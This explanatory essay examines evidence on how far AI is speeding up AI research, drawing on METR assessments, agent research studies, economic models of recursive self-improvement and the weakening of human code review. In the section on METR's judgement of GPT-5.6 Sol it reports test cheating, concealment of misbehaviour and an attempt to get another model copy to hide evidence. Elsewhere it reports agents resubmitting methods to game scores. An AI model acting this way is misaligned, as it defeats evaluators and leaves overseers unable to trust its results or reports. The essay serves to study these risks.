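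Suppose the original run took 104 minutes. Claude Opus 4 would cut it to about 35 minutes, a skilled person to 26 after four to eight hours of work, and Mythos Preview to 2. Mythos Preview's result is excellent, and searching for one improvement after another is a real part of research. But the person would already have saved three-quarters of the original time. The comparison also gives the person at most a day to work, so it doesn't show how far they could get in a month.

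A frontier company's training code has far less waste to remove than the starting code in the test, because experts have spent years optimizing it. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. Even if Claude could make every training run 52 times as fast, people would still have to decide what to train, work out what the results mean and choose the next experiment. In the test, Anthropic has already chosen the goal, and Claude can time the code to find out within minutes whether an idea worked.

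The increase from a 3x speed-up with Opus 4 to 52x with Mythos Preview is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code against a fixed measure. It does not show how much faster Anthropic develops models.

### Why progress can lag behind the share

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of progress, although Claude led a quarter of the research that month. The two findings are compatible because the index leaves out the importance of each task and the time spent waiting between tasks.

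A project might have 20 tasks and take 40 days, with 15 days of staff work and 25 days of training runs. If Claude leads 15 of the tasks and the staff work shrinks to 5 days, the project takes 30 days. That is only a third faster, even though Claude leads three-quarters of the tasks. One of the other five tasks may be choosing the method for the next model. If the researchers choose the wrong one, finishing the other tasks sooner won't help much.

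Progress could also speed up a great deal if Claude led only 5% of the work but that 5% produced most of the better training methods. A rising share is therefore a reason to measure the pace of progress directly, but it can't replace that measurement.

### METR's estimate for October

METR has since made such a measurement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From August to October 2026, according to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but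 METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

The estimate is for progress on well-specified tasks, and it depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could instead suggest one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely.

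Cotra (2026) concludes from the report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for automated R&D. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She also reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On METR's central figures, whether Anthropic has reached the threshold is a closer question than Cotra suggests. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace, so progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The policy's threshold is double. Both of METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether it has been reached, and an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. But Anthropic's August judgement that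 it was below the threshold no longer reflects how much room is left.

Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that speed-up at about five times and disputes an earlier estimate from Anthropic, which implied something like 40.

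| Source | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times, after several months of faster progress |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40 times |

Cotra's figure is higher than Kwa's partly because she expects ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models now make them about 12 times as fast. That would be enough on every estimate except Anthropic's, but staff may be overestimating the gain, as they may have with the fourfold one in March.

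According to Globaia, METR found that the faster progress comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Nobody involved attributes the progress to autonomous research, though the researchers did describe "signs of life".

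## Agents given whole research projects

Two studies from mid-2026 gave AI agents entire research projects and got nearly opposite results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one, agents worked on open questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. In the other, agents worked on ten scored safety problems. They made progress on all ten and beat the ideas of experienced researchers on the seven that people also attempted.

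### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

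Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be divided into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from its reference data. The agent had to design an alarm for these drops that used features specific to such models.

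Each agent ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with a virtual machine, web access, GPU credits and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. The agent could delegate work to subagents and get reviews of its drafts from another copy of the model and from outside AI tools. The researchers intervened three times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for clearer writing.

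### Why the authors rejected the results

The reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and to dense writing that hid what the agent had found. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

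The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no alarm of the requested kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the lead reviewer, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also built a different alarm, which used only the model's predictions and beat two existing methods on artificial data. On real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

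The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It tested traits it had picked by hand, using measures that the reviewers considered potentially circular. A later experiment gave a rival method the same training budget and overturned the paper's main claim.

The agents had started well. Both reviewers found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, and were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents handled hundreds of GPU hours of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But when an idea failed its first test, the agents moved on to a narrower and less interesting one, whereas a researcher might have designed a stronger test or found another way to approach the problem.

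The reviewing copy of the model never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls and the other about 40%, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why they didn't start again.

### What two cases can establish

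Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had held the agents back. Sol found a real dataset to work with, a significant improvement, but it made no original contribution, and its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions. It also managed its budget badly, but this time by spending too quickly. It used the full $3,000 in just over two days and left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing.

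The repeat makes a faulty scaffold a less likely explanation, but it reused one of the same questions. The study covers two papers. One success is enough to show that agents can do the engineering for a research project without help, but two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at the research. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that were the true rate, two rejections in a row would happen about half the time. Neither paper scored close to a weak accept, which is more informative than the number of rejections.

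The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Some of the study's organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The organisers released the reviews and most of the records so that others could check their interpretation. A stronger model might do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

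### Ten safety problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduced ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak". The agents' goals could be measured by a computer.

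Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, and proposes a training method in a short paper.
2. A monitor checks the code. It rejects methods that use test data, copy answers from a stronger model, or differ from the description.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
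4. A separate program scores the new model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the original model's result and a perfect one. The program combines the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

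According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks are good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not merely learned to pass the tests.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comes close to self-improvement, since a weaker model prepared the training data for a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 worked only on the ten measured failures, while Anthropic's full training must address many others, so the similar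 scores don't show that the two training methods are equally good.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On each of the seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at roughly $4 an hour each, cost about $130, excluding GPUs. One researcher working the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200.

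Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers, because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. A researcher who could run even ten experiments would probably have improved on their first idea. The researchers who took part may not have been the strongest in the field, and those at frontier companies might have had more time and better incentives.

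Taking the best of 150 scores also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by two percentage points, the best score would be about five points too high. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The most striking published numbers exaggerate the difference between agents and human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers, but the 20% is the average of six human ideas. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

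Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not, though all the agents had read the same literature. People made a more important contribution by choosing the benchmarks. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The agents also stayed close to published work, and 98% of their methods for one failure used the same known technique. Anthropic's blog calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

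### Scored and open-ended research

The most plausible explanation for the contrast is that only one group of agents had a measurable goal.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question | Reduce a known failure |
| Who decides what counts as evidence | The agent | The researchers, in advance |
| Feedback | AI reviews of drafts | Benchmark scores after each short training run |
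| Attempts | One paper per question | About 150 methods per failure |
| Final judgement | The original authors | Benchmarks and automated audits |

In scored research, an agent can make up for poor judgement by making many attempts. If 149 methods fail and one works, the agent can pick it out by its score. AlphaEvolve also relies on this. In open-ended research, the agent must decide which result would matter and whether an experiment is good enough to trust. An early mistake can then undermine all the later work, as happened when the TabPFN agent rejected six approaches after weak tests.

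The two studies also differ in ways such as the speed of feedback and the standard for success. Improving a small model is easier than writing a paper fit for NeurIPS. A cleaner test would score agents on the TabPFN question by measuring how often their alarms were right on a hidden collection of real datasets. If they did well, they probably failed earlier because they had no score to work with. But the people who built the collection would have done some of the hardest research for the agents.

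However, a score alone is not enough. The agents with open questions also received ratings from AI reviewers, but these did not lead them to better research. Both agents gave too much weight to a lenient outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. The reviewing copy of the model was stricter and mostly answered "weak reject". Repeating the same rating on draft after draft does not reward small steps in the right direction, as a useful score must. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve.

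AI systems have also had some success with open-ended papers. One of three papers from the AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop, and a paper from the system Zochi got into the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. These cases show that agents can sometimes do open-ended work, but they are weak evidence of reliability because a developer can submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

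OpenAI's internal figures fit the explanation less well. TechRadar reports that from August to October its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Code is usually easier to test than an analysis, so if measurability were all that mattered, the order should be reversed. The tasks may differ in difficulty, or the estimates may overstate success on written work, because mistakes in an analysis are harder to notice than a broken program.

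*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this concern to safety research, arguing that many important tasks in the field have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues were unusually well protected against such errors because their reviewers had already worked on the same questions, but a company that gives agents a new question has no such reviewers.

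Direct evidence about research judgement is mixed. Anthropic tested its models on moments where a researcher had made a poor choice, and newer models suggested a better next step more often than older ones. Choosing a next step is a smaller decision than abandoning a whole approach, and the agents given open questions could also make small corrections. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said in November that agents still lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that needed close review before anyone tried it at a larger scale. Another had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer.

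Progress on scored tasks is easier to demonstrate. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models, which would show whether judgement is improving as well.

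### METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Before these studies appeared, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded on 26 June that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D. METR also judged that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

In METR's time-horizon tests, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends greatly on how METR counts these attempts.

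| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of the three methods of scoring cheating attempts is satisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are already scarce. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. The choice of method could determine whether a company had to stop under the LessWrong proposal to halt development at a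 horizon of two months, or about 350 working hours.

METR therefore set all three numbers aside and relied instead on further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. This argument is indirect and would be less convincing for a model that broke with the trend. For Sol, the later TabPFN experiment supports it, because a model that can't make substantial progress on one open question in machine learning is very unlikely to be able to run an entire research programme.

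METR also reported that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI's incident reports included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In scored research, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

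OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The judgement applies only to Sol. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that public models' abilities in this area were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

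## Why useful self-improvement needs less than autonomous research

An AI system that can't run an open-ended research project can still save its developer a lot of money. If a training run costs $100 million, a change that cuts the cost by 1% saves $1 million, whether a person or a model had the idea. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. The developer can spend some of the savings on more experiments for the next model.

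People find such savings slowly. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain, and a frontier run is far more complicated. But even if each 1% cost a hundred times as much to find, spending $250,000 would still save $1 million.

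An agent that finds such a change more cheaply than a person is worth using even if it has poor research taste, provided that someone tells it what to speed up and can check the result. But the easy savings may run out. METR also gave six models a highly optimised version of the speedrun code, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent of this kind to a robot that helps to pick apples, after several observers remarked that AI so far takes only the low-hanging fruit.

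### The work that stays slow

A cheaper training run doesn't by itself bring the next model much closer. That depends on all the work the research team has to do. Let the team's own work on a project take one unit of time, and let AI make a share f of that work s times as fast. The faster share now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f, so the new total is (1 − f) + f/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

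total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 80% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so the team finishes about 3.6 times as fast. If 26% of the work takes no time at all, the other 74% remains, so the team finishes only about 1.35 times as fast. Both cases are illustrations. The 26% is the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August, but it comes from rated tasks, while f is a share of working time.

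| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

A team can work several times as fast without any autonomous research if its members still choose the questions and judge the results, as long as those jobs took up little of their time to begin with. If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating 80% of the work would make the team 5 times as fast, and automating 95% would make it 20 times as fast. That jump gives some support to people who expect dramatic acceleration only when automation is nearly complete.

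Real speed-ups can be smaller or larger than the formula gives. Checking the AI's work is a new task, and if it takes a tenth of the project's original time, the speed-up in the 80% case falls from 3.6 to 2.6. But people also reorganise their work around the tasks that have become faster, so a researcher who used to write one version of an experiment may now write five and run the most promising.

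### Faster researchers and faster progress

A team that finishes its own work 3.6 times as fast still has the same number of chips. Anthropic had this difference in mind in April, when it clarified that its threshold means doubled progress in capabilities and not doubled output per researcher. The simplest way to put numbers on it is to assume that progress depends equally on research labour and computing power:

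progress = labour^½ × compute^½

With the same compute, progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour. The team that became 3.6 times as fast would make about 1.9 times as much progress, and the team that became 1.35 times as fast would make only about 1.16 times as much.

The assumed exponent of one half is probably generous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the spending. They cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, doubling labour gives only 1.26 times the progress, and doubling progress takes eight times the labour. Redwood Research estimates that doubling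 progress takes about five times the labour, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.43.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the same gap in practice. Staff reported a twelvefold gain, but Anthropic's benchmark scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With an exponent of one half, a true twelvefold gain would have made progress about 3.5 times as fast. Either the exponent on labour is below one half, or staff overestimated the gain, or much of the effect has yet to reach a finished model. An overestimate is easy to believe because the twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

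The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even 1.4 would be a considerable acceleration, achieved while people still directed the research.

### Whether researchers can economise on chips

In the equation, researchers can only partly do without computing power. With enough skilled help, though, they might need less of it, because they could plan each experiment more carefully, stop hopeless runs sooner, learn more from small models, and write code that uses chips more efficiently.

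Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. When it is low, extra labour is of little use without more compute, and when it is high, labour can largely replace compute. The equation above has an elasticity of 1. The table shows what happens to progress at other values if labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour doubled | Labour × 10 | Unlimited labour |
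|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the progress | 1.8 times | At most 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times | No limit |

The dispute hardly matters if AI doubles labour, and becomes decisive only when AI multiplies it many times over, which is when people start to talk about an intelligence explosion.

Some evidence suggests that careful thinking can't easily replace chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. OpenAI would probably have used less compute on experiments if careful thinking could replace them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that is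 right, experiments on small models miss many of the best ideas.

There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company that moves compute from experiments to AI labour presumably thinks it was short of labour, although the rise means less if the share started near zero. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae notes that METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

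The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity, by Whitfill and Wu in 2025, was inconclusive. A proper experiment would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### When the loop sustains itself

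A company can speed up once and then stay at the new pace. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to add enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that better AI is enough to make progress speed up without more people, chips or other outside inputs.

Their main model is a loop with three links:

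1. Research effort, which combines people, AI systems and experiments, improves algorithmic efficiency. A more efficient algorithm needs less compute to reach the same capability.
2. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes the next model more capable.
3. The more capable model adds to research effort.

Each link has a strength, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three. Progress accelerates if that product is above 1. Growth continues at a steady percentage rate if it is exactly 1 and, unless people add more inputs, gradually slows if it is below 1.

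Cunningham and colleagues set the strength of the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year. For the second, they use the historical relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the pace steady, the third link must turn those 4.5 points into a rough doubling of research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

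Nobody has measured the third link, so Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening.

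The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it relies on staff estimates of their own gains and treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in all research effort. If labour is half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the effort, and the figure drops to about 4% per point. But recent points may add more than the average. If uplift rose from nothing to twofold over the first 12 points and from twofold to fourfold over the last four, each of those last four would add about 19%, which is above the requirement.

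The 15% requirement is no more certain. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold, which covers all the methods used to build a model and not just pretraining. The tenfold estimate lowers the requirement to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would be enough. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests, the requirement goes up again. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The model can't yet show whether companies meet the requirement, so it is useful mainly for identifying what they would have to measure.

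Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By comparison, reaching 15% per point would take a loop about 1.7 times as strong starting from 9%, or three to four times as strong starting from 4%. Naam still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

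METR's report on Anthropic weakened one of Naam's arguments. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued partly from the absence of any sign of faster progress as of September, two months before the report appeared. His argument from diminishing returns holds up better. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to get better at finding ideas faster than they become scarce, because computers can check the answers in much of AI research, as they can in mathematics. That is true of work on kernels and training speed, but the agents given open questions from unpublished papers failed because they had no such check.

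A loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with the parts of model-building that are easy to verify. Once those gains run out, the parts AI can't improve limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. AI might also become very good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at messier work, so research could accelerate rapidly with a modest effect on the rest of the economy.

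Even a strong self-improvement loop takes time to complete a cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and argues that forecasters have neglected it. If each cycle makes progress 20% faster, the pace doubles in about four cycles, which takes 16 months with four-month cycles but four months with one-month cycles.

None of these conditions requires autonomous research. A company could automate all its research and still have a loop below 1, if ideas became hard enough to find. The loop could also pass 1 with people involved at every stage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the loop can start to amplify itself at any level of capability, possibly before anyone sees progress speed up.

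### Where the gains from faster coding go

Ordinary software companies have much better data on these bottlenecks than AI companies have published. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output in merged pull requests and put no limit on the use of AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

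AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, but these methods tend to underestimate gains that grow with use. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code and by 12% in code begun before 2022, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. AI may therefore help less with a frontier company's old, complex systems than with its new experiments.

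The extra pull requests seem to have been substantive, since pull requests became larger and more of them added features or fixed bugs. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The firm got past this bottleneck largely by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

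That may have been a sensible trade, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and a subtle error in a training run may never lead anyone to reverse a change.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With autocomplete tools, developers saved 40% more changes to their code. Adding interactive agents raised the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, with no matching rise in downloads. For interactive agents, IT Brew reports gains that shrink closer to release, from 741% in lines of code to 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases.

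Amdahl's law can reproduce the main result. If writing code was 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. If the two started with equal weight, that would cap the gain at 26%, however much AI effort a company added. The equal weights are invented for simplicity, but at such a low elasticity AI is a poor substitute for the human part of the work.

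A better training method only has to work. It doesn't need users the way a released app does, so the missing downloads are a poor guide to what happens inside a frontier company. The drop between writing code and finishing something with it is more relevant, because researchers also have to review, test and combine what the agents write.

### Perceived and measured uplift

Surveys of AI users usually find larger gains than trials do. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected speed to overstate value, since people can use AI to rush through work that matters little. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

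METR's trials timed experienced open-source developers on real tasks, with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In the follow-up, which METR (2026) described in February, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result rules out no effect.

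The follow-up probably understates the gain. Some developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, which removed the best cases for AI from the trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that others now run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer reflects how much they finish in a day. METR thinks AI probably did speed up these developers by late 2025, but the trial can't show by how much. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes a fair comparison harder to run.

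Neither the trials nor the surveys are good evidence that research has become four or twelve times as fast. The trials are small and cover tools that companies have since replaced, while the surveys record impressions that METR has found to be quite unreliable. Both do suggest larger gains in 2026 than in early 2025.

### Less time for oversight

Oversight has to keep up with progress, whether people or AI systems produce it. Suppose a company starts building a safeguard a year before it expects to need it, and the work takes a year. If progress then runs at 1.9 times the old pace, as METR estimates it recently has at Anthropic, the company would need the safeguard after little more than six months. At the ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8 times, the company would need it after eight months or just over four. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* makes the same point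 about every other danger from AI, including misuse and mass unemployment.

AI can also speed up safety work, though mainly where a computer can score the result. But governments and outside evaluators don't work twice as fast when a laboratory does.

Partial automation also gives a company more reason to cut human checks. In the earlier example, where 80% of the work became ten times as fast, the share of total time taken by human work rose from 20% to 71%. Halving that human work would raise the total speed-up from 3.6 times to 5.6 times. Before AI, the same cut would have saved only 10% of the time. As agents get faster, a company gains more by having people check less, and the firm that He and colleagues studied did reduce its checking.

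AI research shows signs of the same pressure. Bodkin and colleagues looked at public code from more than 200 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the contributor formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes that did show signs of it, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor a suitable weight, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code. But among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

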